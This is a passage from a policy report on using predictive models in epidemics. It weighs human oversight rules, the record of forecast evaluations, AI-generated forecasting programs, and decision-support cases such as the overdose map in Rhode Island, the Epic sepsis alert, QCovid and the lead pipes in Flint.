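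A second version of the model makes J fall as people see more of the algorithm's mistakes. Raji and Liu cite evidence that even a few wrong alerts about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make clinicians tired of responding. Their simulations used data from a trial with a judge in Wisconsin, so they show how the effect could work but do not measure it in a health department. Raji and Liu also warn that people may behave differently in an experiment that shows them advice in only some cases. An official who sees a model's output for half the districts may treat it differently once it covers all of them.

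### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure.

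Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exemptions for policing and border control. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, so having a human on the loop could be enough. The duty concerning automation bias seems weak given the trial in Pakistan, where physicians trained in evaluating AI output still did worse with flawed advice.

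Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024) lists the high-risk uses. It covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. It also covers systems that assess the health risk posed by a person entering the EU, which would probably include a successor to Eva. A model that forecasts hospital admissions or recommends a lockdown does not clearly fall under any heading, although the decisions it informs affect far more people.

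Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's guidance on health services treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. By the same reasoning, software that ranks people for scarce vaccines would be high-risk, while software that finds elderly residents to remind about an appointment would not.

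None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. If an epidemic began this winter, Article 14 would not bind the health ministries responding to it, but the data protection rules on solely automated decisions would still apply.

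*From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) lists the main concerns of the WHO's non-binding guidance as human autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, inclusivity and equity. These principles leave open whether a person should approve a particular decision.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, test it before use, conduct impact assessments and give people a way to appeal. The instruction applies to federal agencies, but governors and state health departments make most emergency decisions. In a 2026 commentary covered in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that public health agencies are adopting AI tools without adequate vetting and that rules and validation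 standards are fragmented.

### Accountability, appeals and legitimacy

Defenders of human oversight can accept the evidence about accuracy and still object that oversight has other purposes too. The Ethox Centre, a bioethics research centre at Oxford, stresses accountability when AI informs ethical trade-offs, such as who gets vaccines first or whom to quarantine. Mitra and colleagues likewise treat legitimacy and public trust as conditions for using AI in disease surveillance, separate from how well it predicts. Their paper is a philosophical analysis of existing literature and does not test whether human approval increases trust.

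Software might order a woman into quarantine because her phone was near an infected person's, when the two people were in separate flats with a wall between them. Even if the software is right about 99% of contacts, she needs someone who will listen to her explanation and has the power to lift the order. Green himself accepts that fair treatment can require human judgement about individual circumstances, and that automated decisions can leave people without notice or a chance to challenge them.

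A reviewer is also more likely to improve a decision on appeal than during routine approval. She hears about the wall, which was missing from the software's data, whereas an officer approving the original order sees only the data that produced the mistake. But Green warns that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to request one. Appeals must also be quick, since one that takes two weeks cannot shorten a ten-day quarantine.

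Accountability and appeals do not require a person to approve every output. A health minister can answer to parliament for the rule that selects travellers for testing without seeing any passenger's form, and an independent officer can hear complaints about the rule. Requiring a signature on each decision may weaken accountability if it lets the minister blame the person who signed.

The reply is most convincing for decisions like a lockdown. Voters can remove a government that closes their schools, and they have good reason to want an elected official to make that choice even if a model would choose slightly better. The reply is much weaker for a border swab, because a published rule and a complaints desk could settle most of the questions it raises.

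Quarantine orders fall between these cases, because each one restricts a single person's liberty. If the official who signs the order has 72 seconds and a manager who questions every refusal, her signature mainly protects the people who designed the process from blame. It can protect the person facing quarantine if she has time to read the case, information beyond the model's output and the authority to refuse.

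## Can a model be checked while the epidemic is changing?

An officer who has the time and authority to refuse a quarantine order still needs to know how often the software is right. The arguments for advisory models and for automation first differ on whether this can be measured during an epidemic. Luccioni and colleagues argued that researchers could not fully validate many models while knowledge of the disease was changing, whereas Eva's designers compared their estimates with new test results every day. Forecasting has the longest record for judging between these positions, because since 2020 teams have filed millions of epidemic forecasts in public archives before anyone knew the outcomes.

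### Forecasts filed in advance

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, universities, companies and individuals submitted forecasts of deaths for the coming weeks, and later of cases and hospital admissions. The Hub archived every submission, so nobody could change a forecast after seeing the result. It also combined the forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements.

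The teams gave ranges as well as central estimates. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges, but anyone can achieve high coverage with ranges too wide to be useful. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe scores that also penalise width. If a range runs from l to u and should miss the outcome with probability α, its interval score is

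IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of K ranges with the error of the central estimate m. For an outcome y,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all the ranges] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters expect 500 hospital admissions, but one gives a 90% range of 400 to 650 and the other gives 300 to 800. If 520 patients arrive, the narrow forecast scores 15 and the wide one 23. If 700 arrive, the narrow forecast scores 108 and the wide one 83. A forecaster therefore does best over time by stating her real uncertainty.

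Researchers usually compare the score with that of a baseline, which simply expects the latest week's figure to continue.

### Deaths, cases and turning points

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) assessed 28 models that forecast US COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes. It was rarely the most accurate model for a particular state and week, but was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, and one model's 95% ranges contained only 31% of outcomes.

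Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. The models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges.

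Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven teams beat the baseline at state level. The share of reported counts that fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges dropped below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. One likely reason is that reported cases give early warning of deaths, while forecasters have no equally clear early signal of cases.

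The CDC checked these forecasts as the outcomes came in. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half the outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges, even for forecasts made one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the reported cases in most locations fell outside the ranges at every horizon.

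People could check models of a new disease while the epidemic was changing, and detect bad forecasts within weeks. This counts against a strong reading of the 2020 argument. But the checks came after the outcomes, and a good average did not guarantee good forecasts in the next wave. If a model covers 98% of outcomes in 40 quiet weeks and 50% in ten weeks of growth, its overall coverage is about 88%. A hospital manager who sees only that figure will trust the model too much when admissions start to rise.

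### The record since 2022

The CDC's influenza forecasts have since done better. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the simple ensemble that the CDC uses with the baseline over three seasons. The table gives results for forecasts of hospital admissions in states and territories, up to three weeks ahead.

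| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91.4% |

Frutos and colleagues also tried six ways of giving more weight to models that had recently been accurate. At least one of them beat the simple ensemble in every season, but the best method changed from season to season. One that used six weeks of past performance beat the simple ensemble in the first two seasons but did slightly worse in 2024–25, when admissions changed rapidly and peaked more than once. The CDC would have had to choose a method before the season, without knowing which would do best. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* that the ensemble was among the top forecasts in each of the ten seasons they analysed, which is a good reason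 to keep using the simple method.

European results are similar. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers forecasts of influenza-like illness and other acute respiratory infections in 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat the baseline in most countries and weeks, though its forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow.

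During the winter of 2024–25, ministers and hospital managers in England received live 14-day forecasts of hospital admissions. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining models reduced the average error by 58% for influenza but only 2% for COVID-19. The researchers later reran the models in every possible group of three. The live influenza ensemble predicted the number of admissions 47% better than these groups did on average, but it was 22% worse at predicting whether admissions would rise, fall or stay about the same. A manager deciding how many beds to open needs the number, while a minister may care more about the direction, so they could reasonably prefer different models.

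New Zealand's live 28-day forecasts for 2025 were slow to pick up the rise in COVID-19 at the start of the season. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that 99.6% of the influenza data fell inside the 95% ranges, so those ranges were wider than necessary. For a hospital, ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow, but they may lead managers to hold beds empty.

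### Forecasting models written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting programs. The system runs each program on past data, scores it and prompts the language model to improve it. It divides its search between the best programs so far and less explored ones, much as Eva divided its tests between groups of travellers.

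The researchers tested the system on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each period, it used the preceding six weeks of data to choose a program. Its average WIS was 26, about 10% lower than the official ensemble's 29. They also report that 14 AI-generated forecasting strategies beat the official ensemble, but that comparison covered only three forecast dates.

This was a retrospective test, run after the season with data available in May 2025. Such tests can make a model look better than it would have during the season, because the figures have since been corrected and the developers may have improved the method after seeing what went wrong. Live and retrospective results can differ widely, as they did for Influpaint, an influenza model. It treats a season as an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and fills in the weeks that have not happened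 yet. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) reports both its live entries in the CDC's challenge and a later test of the finished version.

| Season and test | Rank by WIS | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, live | 24th of 27 | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| 2023–24, retrospective | 5th of 32 | 48% | 85% |
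| 2024–25, live | 1st of 36 | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| 2024–25, retrospective | 8th of 42 | 51% | 85% |

The live entries came from earlier versions of the model, so the gap reflects later improvements as well as better data. But an official in 2023 could only have used the version that ranked 24th. The live result for 2024–25 also shows the risk of relying on one score. Influpaint ranked first on average error, but nearly half the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

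Google's system has since passed a live test. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (a common respiratory virus) during the 2025–26 American season. An ensemble of its programs consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles, which combine the work of expert teams. Google Research (2026) reports that the system's forecasts ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. The professor who runs those leaderboards is a consultant on the project, but the team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, which limits the room for bias.

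AI can therefore write forecasting models that match or beat the best combined work of human teams, at least for familiar diseases. That matters in an emergency because, as Aygün and colleagues point out, the system can explore ideas in hours or days that would take researchers weeks or months. If a new variant makes last month's model wrong, developers could replace it much sooner. Martinson and colleagues also report success with RSV when there was little past data.

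However, the season was not a severe test of distribution shift. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* notes that no new COVID-19 variant able to escape immunity had spread widely by May 2026. Nobody yet knows how the AI-written models would have done in the first weeks of Omicron, when the CDC's ensemble failed. The search also needs outcomes to score its programs against, and few are available at first when a disease is new.

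Less evidence supports asking a language model to predict the numbers itself than asking it to write a program that makes the forecast, as in Google's system. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. It cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

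*EpiGuard* (2026) presents an agent that uses a language model to assess evidence and select from a pool of forecasting models. In a retrospective case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the agent detected the rise in cases before the official outbreak notice. The result is promising, but one outbreak is not enough to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Human forecasters against models

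Bosse and colleagues compared human and model forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany and Poland, all submitted in real time between October 2020 and March 2021. Researchers and volunteers made predictions one to four weeks ahead, and the team scored their combined forecasts against those of an ensemble of models.

Two weeks ahead, the human forecasts had 11% less error than the ensemble for cases but 26% more for deaths. Models lack an early signal for cases, whereas people may have drawn on news of restrictions or holidays that was missing from the models' data, though the scores do not show whether they did. The human forecasters were also overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow.

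Human judgment may also have helped in the American case forecasts. LNQ-ens1, the most reliable entry in Lopez and colleagues' evaluation, combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team chose by hand each week. It was the only entry whose 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the hand-chosen weights accounted for its success.

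Experts can also predict the total correctly but be wrong about individual diseases. In August 2025, the CDC expected the combined winter peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous year's, and it was about 15% lower. But the CDC also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to the previous one or higher, and it was less than half as high, at 2.0 admissions per 100,000 people compared with 4.2. A hospital could have used that outlook to plan its total number of beds, but would have bought too many COVID-19 drugs if it had used it to order them.

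All these comparisons are about predictions, and someone who forecasts cases well may still choose the wrong measures. Bosse and colleagues' results support combining human and model forecasts, but they do not show that an official should approve each action.

### Models for individual patients

Early clinical models had a much worse record. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a continuously updated *BMJ* review by Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, assessed 31 models in its first edition in April 2020. It rated all of them at high risk of bias, meaning that their reported accuracy was probably too high.

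By its fourth update, the review covered 731 new models or validations of existing ones. Of the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare, 545 were at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. The most common faults were samples that were too small (67%) and poor or incomplete evaluation (56%).

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020 and examined 62 in detail after screening for quality. None of the models was fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Others had merged public datasets that contained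 copies of the same images, which could put the same patient in both the training and the test data.

These failures are the strongest support for the 2020 argument, but the virus did not cause most of them. Testing a model on its own training images would give a misleading result for any disease. Forecasters worked under the same time pressure and checked their models much better. One reason is that the Hub set the same format, deadline and scoring method for everybody, while each clinical team designed its own test.

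The clinical record has improved since. The *BMJ* review's fourth update identified a few models that performed adequately in sound studies, including the deterioration model that Riley and colleagues still want validated again. Such checks matter because performance was generally lower in tests on other patients. In studies at low risk of bias, the chance that a model ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not was between 0.77 and 0.93 when developers tested their own new models, but between 0.56 and 0.78 when researchers tested existing models on other patients. In 2024, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* provided a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, including those that use machine learning. The checklist makes weak tests easier to spot, but researchers still need enough patients and weeks of follow-up to test a model.

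### Ranges that adjust as errors arrive

Forecasters can respond to a model's mistakes before a formal evaluation. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to set the width of a forecast range. For a 90% range, it extends the forecast far enough in each direction to have contained 90% of earlier outcomes. Kraemer and colleagues (2025) mention it as a promising way to measure the uncertainty of deep-learning models. But if the disease changes, the model's errors may be larger than they were last month, which would make the range too narrow.

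Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve part of this problem by changing the width after every outcome. They use the rule

next alpha = alpha + gamma × (target − miss).

Here alpha is the share of past outcomes that the range may leave out, target is the long-run miss rate the forecaster wants, and gamma sets the speed of adjustment. "Miss" equals 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if inside.

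Suppose the target miss rate is 0.10, alpha starts at 0.10, and gamma is 0.05. After a miss, alpha falls to 0.055, so the next range must be wide enough to have contained 94.5% of earlier outcomes. After a hit, alpha rises to 0.105 and the range narrows slightly. Nine hits raise alpha by as much as one miss lowers it, which keeps the miss rate near one in ten.

The rule guarantees long-run coverage without any assumption about how the disease behaves. With these settings, and if the range is made unlimited whenever alpha is zero or less, at most 4 of 20 forecasts can miss, 12 of 100 and 102 of 1,000. An end-to-end system could apply the rule as easily as an adviser could, without anyone having to understand why the model had gone wrong.

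However, keeping the guarantee can make the ranges too wide to use. Three misses in a row lower alpha from 0.10 to −0.035, and the next eight ranges are then infinitely wide. A hospital that receives weekly forecasts would learn nothing from them for two months. Its managers could cap the width, but they would lose the guarantee.

The rule also guarantees nothing about the next forecast. All four permitted misses in a 20-week epidemic could come in the weeks when admissions are rising fastest. And when weekly forecasts are made four weeks ahead, three more go out before anyone knows whether the first was wrong.

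Even perfect coverage would not show what an intervention does. If a government closes schools, the rule compares the forecast only with what happened after the closure.

### What evidence would settle the question

An agency can check a targeting rule for border tests by giving some of the tests to random travellers. Suppose the airport described earlier splits its 850 daily tests equally between random travellers, with a prevalence of 2 in 1,000, and travellers the model selects, with a prevalence of 6 in 1,000. After 30 days it should have found about 26 infections in the random group and 77 in the selected one, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It would also have an up-to-date check each week, but it would find fewer infections than if the model directed every test.

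To check a quarantine system, health authorities need information about the people it would leave alone as well as those it would isolate. They could run it on live data without acting on its output, test a random sample of contacts from both groups, and compare its choices with those officers made for the same people. This would show whether the system or the officers made fewer mistakes, and what kinds of mistakes each made. Authorities would have to repeat the comparison when a new variant or vaccine changed the risk.

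To check a model used for planning hospital beds, researchers need live forecasts from the hospital's own region, and should report separately how often outcomes fell within the forecast ranges in weeks when admissions were rising. Good results in one wave are weak evidence, because a model whose 95% ranges contain only 80% of outcomes has an 11% chance of capturing ten weekly outcomes in a row, even if its errors are independent. Lopez and colleagues found signs that forecasts tended to do well or badly in neighbouring states together, so adding more states strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. To decide whether managers should approve each plan, researchers would also have to compare plans made by managers alone, by the model alone and by managers using the model, and count the patients without beds and the empty beds under each.

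Forecast scores cannot show whether a model is reliable for decisions about school closures or lockdowns. Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish predictions of the most likely future from projections of what would happen in a particular scenario, and a decision to close schools depends on projections. Participants in the WHO forum that Kraemer and colleagues describe proposed using real interventions as quasi-experiments. For example, researchers could record a model's estimate of the difference in outcomes between similar regions that close their schools two weeks apart, then compare it with the actual difference. If the estimates were accurate across many such comparisons, officials would have grounds for trusting the model's advice on school closures. A national lockdown leaves no similar region open for comparison, so no government could validate a system for ordering lockdowns from its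 own experience before the epidemic ended.

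## When has decision support improved or worsened outcomes?

An accurate forecast helps patients only if somebody acts on it. People who want models to stay advisory expect officials to decide better with a forecast than without one. Raji and Liu argue that a model in use works like any other policy, so researchers should compare outcomes with and without it.

When an agency reports that a model worked, it may mean that the model predicted better than the method it replaced, that an official made a different decision because of it, that the response started sooner, or that fewer people fell ill or died. The first three are meant to improve health, but all three can happen without improving it.

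Suppose a model flags 60% of the patients who would otherwise die. Doctors act on half of the flags, three-quarters of those actions come in time, and the treatment then saves one patient in five. Deaths fall by

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 4.5%.

A better model that flags 80% of these patients would raise the figure to 6%. Getting doctors to act on every flag from the old model would raise it to 9%.

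The table ranks six cases by how well the comparison rules out other explanations, with the strongest first.

| Case | Comparison | Kind of result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice for clinicians in Kenya | Random assignment of clinicians | Health | No significant change in treatment failure |
| Overdose map in Rhode Island | Random assignment of towns | Changed decision, in part | Staff looked more often at neighbourhoods marked as high risk |
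| Lead pipes in Flint | One city, with the model and after setting it aside | Changed decision | Share of digs that found lead fell from 70% to 15% |
| Sepsis alert in American hospitals | The same hospitals before and after COVID-19 arrived | Prediction | More alerts for fewer patients |
| Outbreak detection in Africa | Earlier and later detection times | Faster detection | Seven days fell to two |
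| QCovid in England | Predictions checked on other patients | Prediction | Good ranking of people by risk |

Eva would sit near Flint in this ranking, because its evaluation measured infections found and not illness.

### Better treatment plans, similar health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in 16 Kenyan clinics, measured patients' health directly. It randomly assigned clinical officers (clinicians who treat patients but are not doctors) to use the electronic medical record with or without help from a language model. The trial covered 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

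ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) reports that clinicians with the AI tool wrote better diagnostic notes and treatment plans than those without it, but treatment failure did not differ significantly between the two groups. Reviewers found no sign that the tool had harmed patients, and an exploratory analysis suggested lower spending on antibiotics in the group with the tool.

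One possible reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes. If 3% of treatments normally fail and the tool prevents one failure in ten, researchers would need about 48,000 patients in each group to detect the benefit reliably. The trial therefore does not rule out a small improvement in health, but it shows why an agency should not treat better documentation as evidence that patients are healthier.

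### An overdose map in Rhode Island

PROVIDENT tested predictions in a slower emergency, the American wave of overdose deaths. It used a machine-learning model trained to pick out the 20% of Rhode Island neighbourhoods where the risk of these deaths was highest over the next six months. Those neighbourhoods consistently contained more than 40% of the deaths.

In *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data from the Environment (PROVIDENT)*, Marshall, Alexander-Scott and colleagues planned to randomly assign each of Rhode Island's 39 cities and towns to one of two groups. Both would keep the usual overdose data and supplies, but only one would get predictions of which neighbourhoods were at high risk. The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2024. Staff at local organisations used an online map that highlighted the high-risk neighbourhoods in some towns and covered the other towns with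 cross-hatching. The map was decision support because staff still chose where to send outreach workers and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues tested whether the highlighting made a difference. Among neighbourhoods that the model marked as high risk, they compared those highlighted on the map with those whose predictions were hidden from staff. The table shows the share of each group that staff clicked on at least once. The ratios account for differences in poverty, past overdoses and other characteristics.

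| Period | Marking visible | Marking hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31 to 2.14) |
| June to November 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00 to 4.86) |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93 to 1.78) |
| July to December 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50 to 3.86) |
| December 2023 to July 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67 to 1.42) |

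The predictions clearly attracted attention in the first and fourth periods, but the effect had vanished by the fifth. Skinner and colleagues suggest that some staff kept returning to neighbourhoods the model had marked earlier. Clicks are also weak evidence of decisions, since the 36 users opened 630 of the 809 neighbourhoods at least once but submitted assessments or plans for only 84.

*Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons for the modest use. Four organisations joined, but one left early because it had moved its staff to other services in high demand. In focus groups about six months after the launch, workers at the remaining three described short staffing, people covering several jobs, and repeated exposure to trauma. The map could help teams decide where to go, but it could not relieve the staff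 shortage. The researchers had paid the organisations to attend training and supplied iPads, yet asked them only to log in and complete one neighbourhood assessment every six months.

The two sources below do not report whether fewer people overdosed in the PROVIDENT trial. Syfrah (2021), a copy of the trial's registry entry with later updates, records that the researchers posted results on 9 April 2026 but does not give the figures. NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), a notice for a webinar that month, mentions a discussion of the findings but does not report them. The uptake figures do not measure overdoses, so this section treats PROVIDENT as evidence about attention rather than health.

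The main outcome will need careful interpretation because it combines fatal and non-fatal overdoses. Suppose a town has 100 overdoses, ten of them fatal, and extra naloxone saves three of those ten people. If someone calls an ambulance for each survivor, the total is still 100. The original plan counted emergency department visits for non-fatal overdoses, but the registry entry now counts ambulance runs. These miss people whose friends revive them without calling for help, so more naloxone could lower the count without preventing an overdose.

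The same three organisations also worked across both groups of towns. If an outreach team moved ten hours a week from a town without predictions to a town with them, overdoses might rise in the first and fall in the second. The trial would then show a difference between the groups even if the state had no fewer overdoses overall.

The likely benefit was small from the start. If the neighbourhoods on the map contain 40% of deaths, and extra outreach there prevents a fifth of them, deaths fall by 8% across the town. If outreach workers reach only half of those neighbourhoods, the figure is about 4%. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* describes how hard such effects are to detect, even without a model. Some communities in that trial introduced hundreds of measures, including wider access to medication for addiction. They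 had 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 51.7 in the others, a gap of about 9% that was not statistically significant.

### A sepsis alert after the patients changed

A distribution shift can turn advice that staff tolerate into a hindrance. The University of Michigan's hospital used software from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis. Before 2020, a fever in hospital often pointed to a bacterial infection, but COVID-19 then filled wards with patients whose fevers came from a virus. In a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson and colleagues explained that this change led to spurious alerts, and that the hospital's clinical AI committee switched the model off in April 2020.

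In a 2021 study in JAMA Network Open, Wong and colleagues counted the same model's alerts at 24 American hospitals. Between the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

Some of the extra alerts were probably correct. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The alert counts measure the burden on staff but do not measure whether any patient was harmed.

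The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Nurses and doctors were in the loop for every alert, since nothing happened to a patient unless they acted. They could ignore a bad alert, but it still took up their time, and ignoring it didn't prevent the next one. The remedy came from a committee that reviewed the alerts as a whole and had the authority to stop them. Such a committee has to exist before the emergency, because a hospital filling up with patients in April 2020 would have struggled to start deciding who could turn software off.

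### QCovid and the shielding list

England used a risk model called QCovid to extend protection to more people. It estimates a person's chance of catching COVID-19 and dying of it from their age, ethnicity, weight, local deprivation and the medical conditions in their general practitioner (GP) records. Clift and colleagues published the model in the BMJ in 2020, after testing it on patients whose records they had not used to build it. Among those patients, the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for about three-quarters of COVID-19 deaths.

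In February 2021 the government used QCovid to add up to 1.7 million people to the shielding list of those at very high risk, whom it advised to stay at home. Those under 70 also moved up the queue for a vaccine. Many older people on the list had already received an invitation because of their age.

GP records often lacked a patient's weight or ethnicity. NHS Digital, which ran the calculation, filled these gaps with cautious values that tended to raise the estimated risk, so a fairly healthy person with an incomplete record could end up on the list. The estimate was good enough for vaccination, where a mistake meant one early dose, but questionable for shielding, where it could mean weeks of needless isolation.

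Doctors could remove patients from the list afterwards, but nobody had to approve each name before the letters went out. Under this report's definitions, the listing was therefore end-to-end with doctors on the loop, even though shielding was only advice. A doctor who knew the patient could correct a missing weight, which the model could not do. But with hundreds of new names on the list, most doctors probably learned of such errors when patients queried their letters.

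Clift and colleagues found that QCovid ranked people well by risk. The benefit of being listed as high-risk depended on what the list was used for. Vaccines reduced deaths, so vaccinating people at high risk earlier very probably helped. The case for shielding is weaker. Snooks and colleagues reported in 2023 that people on the original shielding list in Wales did not have a lower rate of known infection than the rest of the population. But they were also sicker and visited hospitals more often, where some caught the virus, so the comparison does not prove that shielding failed. That list was also based mainly on diagnoses, not on QCovid.

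The NHS added people to its list if their estimated risk passed a fixed cut-off, so researchers could learn more about the effect of listing by comparing people just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only the first received the letter. If deaths drop sharply just above the cut-off, the listing is the likely cause.

### What happened when Flint set its model aside

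Flint, Michigan, shows what a model can add when the thing it predicts does not change, as viruses and people's behaviour do. After lead contaminated the city's water, officials had to find the lead pipes running to individual homes, but their records were poor. University researchers built a model that used property records and the results of earlier digs to predict which homes had lead pipes.

Alexis Madrigal reported the results in The Atlantic in 2019. In 2017, crews guided by the model dug at 8,833 homes and found pipes to replace at 6,228 (70%). The city then hired AECOM, an engineering company, to run the programme, and the crews stopped following the model. By mid-December 2018 they had dug at another 10,531 homes and found pipes to replace at 1,567 (15%). At the 2017 rate, crews would have found that many homes with pipes to replace in about 2,200 digs.

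Part of the fall was inevitable because crews had already visited many of the homes most likely to have lead pipes, but that cannot explain all of it. Madrigal found that crews dug little in one part of the city where the model expected most homes to have lead pipes, and that nearly every home where they did dig there had them.

Residents who had watched their neighbours get new pipes wanted to know about their own, and the city wanted to give them an answer. Digging at every home on a street does that, even for families whose pipes turn out to be copper, but the hit rate doesn't include this benefit. The model's builders could reasonably reply that digging everywhere made families with lead pipes wait longer. Neither the hit rate nor the number of digs measures how much lead people drank, which also depended on water filters and how quickly pipes were replaced.

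This is the clearest case of officials making worse use of a limited budget after setting a model aside, at least if the aim was to remove lead quickly. The setting was also unusually favourable for a model, because each dig produced a definite result the same day, and that result would still be true a year later.

### Faster detection in 2026

Recent reports from public health agencies are mostly about speed. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for the WHO in Africa, says epidemic intelligence reduced the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. One of the tools scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. It is used in 44 of the region's 47 countries, and health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo consult it daily in the current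 Ebola outbreak. Forecasting models also help staff check rumours and clusters of unexplained deaths.

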